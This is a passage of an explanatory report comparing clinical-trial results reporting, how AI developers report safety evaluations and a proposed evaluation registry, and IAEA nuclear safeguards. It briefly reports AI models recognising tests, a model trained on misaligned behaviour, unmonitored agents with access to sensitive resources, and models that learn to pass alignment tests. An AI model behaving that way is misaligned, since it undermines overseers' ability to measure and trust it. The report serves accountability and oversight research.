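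### Late results and rare fines

Sponsors have been much slower to report results than to register. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, downloaded the registry every month from March 2018 to September 2019. Of 4,209 trials due to report under the 2017 rules, 41% had reported within a year and 64% had reported at all. Compliance wasn't improving, and DeVito and colleagues put this down to a lack of enforcement.

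Companies reported results on time more often than universities and hospitals, and the US government's own trials were the least likely to be on time, according to Scimex, a science news service. This is evidence against the view that results go missing mostly because companies hide bad news for profit. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, took that view in 2026, saying that companies suppress unfavourable results "far too often". In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) attribute missing results to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. They are lawyers who advise the industry, but the poor record of universities and government agencies supports their explanation. Companies also have a reason to be careful that universities usually lack. They have to certify that they have followed the registry rules when they submit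 certain applications to sell a product, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out.

The daily fine gives a sponsor little reason to hurry, because it can't begin until 30 days after the FDA sends a formal notice. The FDA first sends a warning called a pre-notice, then reviews the trial again before deciding whether to issue the formal notice. Until then, a sponsor that does nothing risks a single fine of up to $15,107. The law also allows injunctions and criminal prosecution.

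The FDA sent its first formal notice to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law was passed. It had already sent more than 40 pre-notices, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *I Know There Was Something I Forgot to Do*. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices and eight notices by April 2026. The column for fines in the FDA's public list of the eight notices is empty.

The FDA, whose list shows no notices dated 2025, became more active in 2026. On March 30 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about some 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or hadn't passed the registry's quality check. The FDA (2026) also disclosed that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. That is somewhat better than the 36% DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the FDA didn't say which years its figure covers, so the two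 may not be comparable.

The case of Duchesnay, a Canadian company that tested a drug for morning sickness in pregnant adolescents, shows how slowly the formal process moves. Duchesnay entered results in the registry's system in June 2022 but never completed the submission. The FDA sent a pre-notice almost four years later, in March 2026. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, in October.

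The FDA's letters can be useful even though the agency is reluctant to fine anybody. Califf and colleagues say the stepwise approach has been very effective for the trials that received notices. The small number of formal notices is consistent with that, but it is also consistent with an agency that seldom follows up. European regulators have published better evidence that reminders work. After Belgium's regulator contacted sponsors about 577 trials with missing results, they uploaded results for 45% of them, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. In Denmark, sponsors published results for about 230 of roughly 300 trials. If most late reporting comes from neglect, a letter is an easy remedy, and the FDA's main failure was to send so few before 2026. A letter will do less about a sponsor with something to hide, which can wait for the formal notice and report within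 the 30 days.

Some sponsors can avoid a deadline because it is counted from the date a trial collects its last primary data, and the sponsor supplies that date. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work showing that some researchers left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. Permitted delays also make it harder to judge whether results are late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. Many of these drugs were new, so their sponsors may have been allowed to delay reporting.

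The first results from the new European system are no better. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Till Bruckner, founder of the campaign group TranspariMED, describes a study he led of the first 234 trials due to report on CTIS. Sponsors reported results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and published nothing of substance for the other 98. The team also found 47 supposed results documents that lacked data on a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. Bruckner said sponsors could upload "literally any junk in PDF format" because regulators never looked inside. Counting uploaded files would not have revealed this. The American registry requires structured tables and has staff who check them, so an empty submission is harder to pass off as a result.

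The EMA has since added email reminders and tools that let national regulators track missing results, and promised to publish the number of trials with results by the end of 2026. Bruckner's study appeared when the system was new, so compliance may improve as sponsors get used to it. In the United States, the Bennett Institute at Oxford runs a public tracker that names sponsors whose results are overdue, because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance itself, according to the institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* The tracker can exist only because sponsors have to register their trials.

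### Trials of medical AI

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers register tests of AI systems in advance. A trial might compare doctors who use software to find tumours on scans with doctors who don't. Researchers who searched trial registries found 1,106 completed trials of AI in medical care, but only 101 had published results, according to Informa Connect's *Study raises transparency concerns about clinical trials involving AI*. Among the few trials with results in both a registry and a journal, the two versions never agreed completely.

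The figure of 101 overstates the problem somewhat, because some of the trials had finished too recently to have results. Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* by following 316 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov for three years after they ended. Only 65 disclosed results in the registry or a journal in that time, leaving 79.4% undisclosed. Trials disclosed results more often than observational studies did, and randomized trials had the highest rate, but it was still only 36.5%.

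The true rate is probably higher, because Maru and colleagues counted an article only if it was linked to the study's registration number and contained certain AI terms. Informa Connect reports that only 1,863 of 28,248 articles on medical AI gave a registration number. Most of the others probably didn't describe registered trials, but some researchers who did register must have left the number out, and Maru and colleagues could easily have missed their articles.

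Medical AI also looks less unusual when compared with other research. The disclosure rate for AI trials was 30.1% after three years. Maru and colleagues cite earlier studies that found rates of 60.7% for cancer trials after two years, but only 35.9% for trials at American academic medical centres. Many AI studies are small and exploratory, and a hospital that tries out software and finds it unhelpful may not report the results.

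Most of the researchers had no legal duty to report results, because only 59 of the 842 completed studies in the full sample involved an FDA-regulated product. Of those 59, 14 (24%) posted results on the registry within three years, compared with 32 (4%) of the other 783. Some of the studies had finished less than three years earlier, and the regulated ones probably differed in other ways, such as having more experienced sponsors. Still, researchers studying regulated products were about six times as likely to post results, even though the FDA has not yet listed any fines.

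## Registering and reporting AI evaluations

A doctor can look up a drug trial in a registry and see that its results are overdue. No such registry exists for tests of frontier AI models. The public usually learns about a test from a report that the developer publishes after it has the results.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, is a good example of what these documents contain. It covers the model's ability to help make chemical and biological weapons, hack into computers and speed up AI research. It also covers how often the model refuses harmful requests and how it behaves as an agent working through tasks on a computer. Some results are unflattering. When Anthropic tested its models as agents without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often.

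A risk report can also cover models that the company hasn't released. Anthropic (2025) piloted the format with a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which METR reviewed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument in numbered claims, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in its report. For example, the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

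Developers publish some bad news, but they decide how much. Amodei conceded in September 2026 that although Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require some disclosure, but the companies still write the documents.

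Anthropic has fair reasons for leaving out some safety information. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. But a reader can't distinguish such an omission from an embarrassing result that the company dropped. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that the model matched or beat two earlier ones on all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card". Anthropic may have run no others, but nobody outside the company can check. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent cards from several of the largest developers and found very little about why the developers chose their tests or whether they had run others that went unreported.

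Some conclusions don't rest on tests. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A company can choose survey questions and respondents as selectively as it can choose tests, so a registry that covered only automated tests would miss some of the most important evidence.

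### Three reports and a checklist

A comparison of three reports from spring 2025 shows more exactly what developers leave out. It used *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which was published in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover what threat a test is meant to detect, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the best performance out of the model, the results, how human experts did, and what the developer concluded. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

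In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object. McCaslin was also the standard's lead author. The companies had written their reports before the standard existed, so low scores don't mean that they ignored it.

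The scores were still low. For their best-documented tests, the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini report 5 of 19. The o3 report did so for 11 of 20 criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. But the companies had different gaps. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could improve a good deal by adopting its rivals' reporting practices.

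No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers had prompted and equipped the model, or named a concrete result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. The last omission matters most for registration, because a company that hasn't said which results would be worrying can describe almost any score as reassuring.

Small details of how a test is run can change its conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggests that the new model was no more dangerous. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, asked them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably obscured the difference. SecureBio published its recommended method only after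 OpenAI's report came out, so there is no reason to suspect that OpenAI chose the easier version to hide anything.

In its report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the experts, who took the harder version of the virology test, but readers of the original report could not have told from it that the model was near expert level.

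Comparing models was still difficult in 2026. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, looked at the models released around the start of September and found that developers often ran different tests, or the same test with different versions, tools or settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none. Most of the tests are ordinary capability tests rather than safety tests, so the figures reflect the industry's habits more than its most careful reports.

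Reuel and colleagues also included a field for a link to a preregistered plan, which was empty for all 635 tests in their collection. Some of the tests may still have had such plans, because most of the data came from sources that may have had no place for a link. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AISI uses preregistration, partly to speed up its own work. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes the practice as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

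### A sample entry

Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators register a test's purpose, method and planned analysis, either publicly or with a trusted outside body. Afterwards, the evaluators would file a final report explaining every departure from the plan.

The table shows what an entry might look like for an invented model and an invented hacking test.

| Field | Plan, filed before testing | What a reader could catch later |
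|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | Release candidate 3, safeguards off | Results from an older, weaker version |
| **Test and primary outcome** | Share of attempts in which the model takes over a simulated company network | A switch to "average number of steps completed" |
| **Number of attempts** | 20 | A report on only ten of them |
| **Tools and budget** | Standard hacking software, up to $200 and 24 hours per attempt | Results from runs stopped at $50 |
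| **Threshold for concern** | Two or more successes | A threshold raised to five after the results came in |
| **Planned response** | Delay release until outsiders have tested the safeguards | A release on schedule, with no outside test |
| **Results due** | 30 days after the last attempt | No results |

Suppose the model takes over the network in three of the 20 attempts, all among the last ten and after spending more than $50. Without the entry, the developer could truthfully write that the model failed ten times in a row, or that it never succeeded on a budget of $50. A reader who had seen the entry would ask about the other ten attempts and the rest of the budget, and would know that three successes should have delayed the release.

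The number of attempts matters even if the developer reports a whole batch honestly. If the model's true success rate is 10%, the chance of at most one success in 20 independent attempts, which would keep it below the threshold, is:

**0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.39, or 39%**

If each batch of 20 has a 39% chance of staying below the threshold, a developer that runs three batches and publishes only the best has about a 77% chance (1 − 0.61³) of getting at least one below it. Drug companies could also run several trials and publish only the best, but a batch of AI tests may take only a few days.

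The entry should also specify in advance how the testers will score the answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* examined whether the software around a model makes it less safe, and found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. The researchers registered 29 such choices in advance. They didn't follow the list exactly, but readers can use it to see where they departed from it.

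Developers would probably resist the planned response field most, since it commits them to something expensive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored companies' existing safety policies and found a median of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. The policies were often too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that combined the best practices of all its rivals would have scored 54%, so companies could already have made stricter promises.

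A registered test can still be a bad one. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a set of tests somebody built. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what each evaluation measured and what claims that supports. Registering an evaluation doesn't answer the second question. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* concedes the same about predictive software, but argues that writing down the aim first helps researchers notice when their measure has drifted away from it.

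*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about this that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. A registry could start now with hacking evaluations, because a successful hack is easy to recognise. An entry for a loss-of-control evaluation would at least record what the company thought it was measuring, but the company's threshold for concern would be closer to a guess.

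### Registering models instead

Several governments keep registers of dangerous products, and some researchers want one for AI models. A register of models would differ from a register of evaluations. The FDA, for example, has rules for clinical trials and also keeps a list of drugs on the market. An inspector can use the list to find out who makes a pill, but not whether the company hid an unfavourable trial.

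*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government run a register of frontier models. Developers would have to enter a model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. They would report its size, the computing power and data used in training, its general design, how they protect it from theft and how they monitor it after release. The register would not be a licensing system, and the government would keep sensitive information confidential. A developer that failed to register would be fined a percentage of its annual turnover, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered. That last rule might push developers to register more strongly than the fines would, since an unregistered model would lose customers immediately.

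Developers would also have to submit the methods and results of their evaluations, but only after testing. The government would therefore have no list of planned tests to compare with the results and might not notice if a test was missing. McKernon and colleagues would also let developers group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable ones. This saves paperwork, but an evaluation registry needs to record exactly which version was tested. The model register and the evaluation registry would work well together if every version had a number in the former and developers had to quote it in each evaluation entry.

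It is less clear who should run an evaluation registry. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run model registers. In *Accelerate AI Trust*, Vulcano, Holmes and colleagues call for a voluntary registry of successes and failures of AI used in running clinical trials. They would accept an industry-wide body running it if its governance was transparent and it had no commercial stake in the results. Many drug trial sponsors missed even legal deadlines, so a voluntary registry of AI evaluations would probably attract the developers with the least to hide.

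### Would it work for AI?

Developers keep training a model while they test it, so a test plan may be out of date before anyone carries it out. When drug researchers change their plans, they file dated amendments that leave the original visible. When a company changes a drug's formulation late in development, regulators may ask for a small "bridging" study to show that the earlier results still apply. A developer could likewise repeat a sample of its tests on the final version of a model. Carro and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which tests will track progress during development and which are for the finished model. Only the second group would need full registry entries, which would spare developers from registering hundreds of routine checks.

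Exploratory work is harder to plan. Many of the most worrying behaviours turn up when a tester tries something odd, so researchers could not have listed them in a registry beforehand. Researchers can still explore under registration, as long as they don't present an unplanned finding as a planned one. American drug law also requires a company testing an unapproved drug to tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected suspected side effect within 15 days, or seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. A similar rule for AI would cover the discoveries that a registry can't. Defining a serious surprise would be difficult, because AI testers have far less experience of judging odd behaviour than doctors have of judging side effects.

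Publishing a biological or cyber test could help an attacker, who might learn which steps of weapon-making a model is good at. One answer is a sealed registry entry, with a public date and title but confidential contents. American law allows something similar for medical devices. When a manufacturer registers a trial of a device the FDA hasn't yet cleared, the registry normally hides the entry until the FDA clears it. For AI, a government institute could hold the full plan and later confirm that the developer followed it. STREAM similarly gives a company credit for a detail it withholds for security reasons if an outside party vouches for it.

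Delayed release works better for hacking tests than for biological ones. The details of a software flaw do less harm once the company has repaired it, but a recipe for a virus may be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. Drug regulation has no good way to handle information that must stay secret indefinitely, because it usually delays release for commercial reasons. Some entries would have to stay sealed permanently, and the public would have to trust whoever had read them.

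Drug trial registration also offers no remedy for test questions that leak into training. A model's training data may include anything on the internet, including the registry, and a model that has seen the questions can score well without having the skill, or learn to recognise the test. A registry entry could identify a test without printing its questions. Reed and colleagues argue that one example question is enough to help readers and reveals little about the rest. But a developer that runs the test itself has the questions, so for the most important tests an outside evaluator would have to keep them and regularly write new ones. Even that wouldn't stop a developer from training its model on very similar problems. Cotra points out that outsiders already find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests.

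The biggest difference from medicine may be that an AI developer could easily rehearse a test before registering it. A drug company can't secretly run a large trial first, because it needs hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients. An AI developer could run a test privately overnight, see the result and then register a plan that was sure to succeed. Carro and colleagues hope that outside feedback on plans would discourage this, since a reviewer might demand changes that made the rehearsal useless. Feedback would help with a new test but not with a standard one, where there is little to change. Somebody independent would need access to the developer's computing records to catch a rehearsal.

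## How international nuclear inspectors check a declaration

Checking an AI developer's account against its computing records would resemble the IAEA's work with nuclear material since the 1960s. Governments tell the agency how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is, and its inspectors check these declarations on site.

### From declaration to conclusion

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and the sites that handle it. It also describes each site's layout and how material moves through it, so that the agency can decide where to measure. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) recounts that the agency used to receive these descriptions as little as six months before a plant opened and had to fit its equipment into a finished building. States must now send preliminary information as soon as they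 decide to build.

Each site's operator periodically measures its nuclear material and lists all of it by type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors compare the list with the plant's records, then with the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna. The first reprocessing plant the agency inspected was West Valley, in New York state. In 1969, inspectors there mostly watched the staff take measurements and copied down the readings. Ehinger and Johnson say the main lesson was that the agency needed to take more measurements of its own.

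Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they can assume the contents haven't changed and needn't measure them again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

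The agency draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the three kinds of information the agency uses: the state's reports, the agency's own findings, and other sources, including satellite images, news reports and tips from other governments. Analysts look for contradictions among them. A state that forges its accounts also has to keep them consistent with its imports, its scientists' publications and satellite images.

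The IAEA usually concludes only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. For some states, it concludes that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use, which means it has found no sign of secret material or activities. It had drawn this broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to a statement by the EU (2026). The IAEA drew no conclusion for 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. These 15 states have little or no nuclear material, and an old form of agreement exempts them from most checks.

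### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors can't look for every missing gram, so the IAEA has set a threshold called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

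The timeliness goal sets how quickly the agency should detect the loss of one significant quantity. It depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The table combines the agency's estimates of that time with the goals that Lyman (2005) gives in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
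|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

By the estimates in the first row, a state that had everything else ready could turn stolen plutonium into bomb parts before the month was up, so the agency could meet its goal and still be too late to prevent it. The estimates leave out the time the state would also need to move the material and assemble the weapon. The agency can relax these goals for states with the broader conclusion, on the reasoning that they have no secret plant to process stolen material.

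### Balancing the books

The agency's basic method is material accountancy, which compares the measured amount of nuclear material with the amount the records say should be there:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

At a site that stores whole fuel assemblies, the difference between the declared amount and the amount inspectors find should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Checking is harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. The plutonium passes through the plant as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the equipment, and no measurement is exact.

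For example, a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year might start the year with 500 kg, take in 8,000 kg and ship out 7,900 kg. It should then have 600 kg left. If the staff find only 560 kg, the 40 kg shortfall equals five significant quantities, but it could be measurement error. The agency expects an error of about 1% at such plants, a standard that dates from the 1970s. For this plant, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, which is twice the shortfall.

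The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so errors larger than this are common. If the agency wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, it can raise the alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 × 80, or 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of crossing that line, a theft has to be another 132 kg larger:

**Smallest loss detectable with 95% confidence = 3.29 × 80 kg = 263 kg**

This amount is enough for about 33 bombs. A theft of 8 kg would raise the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% false alarm rate. Even a theft of 80 kg would go undetected about three times in four.

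Marvin Miller of MIT published a calculation like this in 1990 for Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant then planned in northern Japan. He put the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg. The figure is so large because of the plant's scale. An older plant at Karlsruhe in Germany produced only about 300 kg of plutonium a year, so the same 1% error would have meant an uncertainty of 3 kg and a smallest detectable loss of about 10 kg. Rokkasho has still not provided a full test because its completion date keeps slipping, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

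The agency responded to this problem by adopting a looser standard, based on what existing instruments could detect, and later stopped using it. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that the agency should have improved its safeguards instead of lowering the standard to fit them.

### Shorter periods and more cameras

One way to reduce the uncertainty is to balance the books more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant between balances.

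| Balance | Plutonium handled | 1% error | Smallest loss detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

On these figures, a weekly balance would detect the sudden theft of a single significant quantity. But a large plant needs about a week to clean out its equipment and measure everything, so weekly balances would leave no time for normal operation. Operators instead estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. The safeguards plan for Rokkasho requires a balance every month, according to *Evaluation and development plan of NRTA measurement methods*. The table also overstates how well balances would detect theft, because it leaves out errors in measuring the plutonium inside the plant, which are just as large over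 a short period as over a long one.

Slow theft is harder to detect. A thief who took 0.15 kg a week would have 8 kg after a year, but each theft would be a tenth of the weekly error. Inspectors can add up the weekly results. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty over the year is about 11 kg. But if one badly calibrated instrument reads 1% too high every week, the errors accumulate and the uncertainty is back to 80 kg. Frequent balances also produce more false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each week, a plant would have two or three a year, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many may ignore the alarms or switch them off.

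Cameras and seals help because a thief has to get the plutonium out of the building as well as hide the gap in the accounts. At Karlsruhe, inspectors also copied readings from the chart recorders on 25 tanks. The recorders belonged to the operator, but anyone faking a transfer would have had to falsify several charts consistently. However, Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals can't cover much of the maze of pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant.

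Experts disagree about how well the combination works. The US National Academies concluded that safeguards like the IAEA's should be able to detect any significant diversion from declared stocks. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had seen no report claiming that the agency could meet its detection goals at Rokkasho. He also noted that the agency must share a laboratory there with the operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering. The statistics support Lyman when accountancy is considered alone. How much the cameras and seals add is hard to measure because nobody has a sample of real thefts to test them on.

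### Discrepancies at real plants

Real plants have lost track of more than one significant quantity. By 1994, a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator believed it was powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument for measuring this powder was accurate only to about 15%, or 10 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

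At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The operator had said in 2001 that its near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational". The plant's nuclear accountants spotted the loss in March 2005, before any safety instrument revealed it. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, also had access to the data, but Lyman found no sign that they had noticed the loss any earlier.

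Nobody has shown that anyone stole plutonium in either case. But a one-month goal means little if a gap takes months to notice and years to explain. The Tokai dispute also shows that an inspector's doubts can persist when the only way to settle them is expensive and requires the operator's agreement.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The agency's most serious failure was missing a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, and measurement error did not cause it. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material. They discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, though part of it was in buildings at a site they had been visiting for years. The accounts for the declared material had given little hint of the programme because most of it was outside them. In practice, inspectors went only where Iraq had declared material.

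The agency began reforms in 1993 that led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to sign. States that sign must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. They can also go to a suspicious site without first accusing the government of cheating. The IAEA could already request a "special inspection", but such a request was close to an accusation, and the agency has hardly ever made one.

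By June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA (2025). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure under these stronger agreements, while the older ones had repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. This record is encouraging, but it can't include failures that nobody has discovered, and the states that accept the strictest inspections are mostly those with nothing to hide. North Korea never signed the protocol. Iran signed but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

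The protocol doesn't guarantee that inspectors will find a secret site. Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded this. Inspectors need some idea of where to look, and they often get it from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and better satellites but also their own political interests.

A state that accepts the protocol and receives the broader conclusion can qualify for lighter routine inspections, which gives the agency more time to look for secret sites. Kuperman and colleagues think this trade is risky because it depends on the agency's ability to find every secret site, and because a state could send stolen material to another country for processing. The Iraq case supports looking beyond declared sites, but it does little to justify inspecting those sites less.

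### North Korea

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one batch. The agency's inspectors analysed samples of the plutonium and the waste, and quickly found that they didn't match. The samples indicated that plutonium had been separated in several batches over several years, so the country probably had more than it had declared. Satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste.

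The agency asked for a special inspection of both sites in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which urged the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production, and inspectors monitored the closed plants. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

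Safeguards are meant to give warning, and detection gave other governments more than a decade of it. The warning helped, since the freeze lasted eight years, but diplomats had to negotiate the freeze, and the agency had no incentives to offer or penalties to threaten. A national regulator has a much easier task with a company, which can't expel inspectors and carry on trading.

### Iran

Iran hid an enrichment programme until exiles exposed it in 2002, and it never fully answered questions the agency raised in 2019 about possible undeclared material. Even so, before the attacks of June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At that level the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

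On June 12, 2025, the agency's board declared that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. The agency stopped its inspections during the attacks. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites later that year under an agreement signed in September (IAEA, 2025), but they didn't get into the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026.

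Inspections briefly seemed possible again in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed an interim accord. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the accord required inspections, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said none were planned, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). Grossi said inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

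They still hadn't been able to do so in November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, and by then it had not seen Iran's for about 17 months. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the first attacks began, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026).

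Iran says it will resume inspections when the military threats stop. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV, reported its ambassador's argument that blaming Iran for the interruption meant blaming the victim. Iran also fears that information given to inspectors could leak to its enemies. That fear has some basis, since an accurate list of sites is useful to anyone choosing targets. But it doesn't explain why Iran hasn't told the agency what happened to the uranium, and uncertainty about the stock gives Iran bargaining power. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

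The Security Council is divided over Iran. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the mandate of a panel of experts on the country, Newsroom America reports. The agency therefore has a clear legal right to inspect but no means of using it. A later visit can't fully make up for the lost time. If inspectors eventually find less than 440.9 kg, they will have to work out whether the rest is under rubble, was destroyed or is in a hidden store, without camera footage or an unbroken chain of seals.

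### Who has to accept inspection

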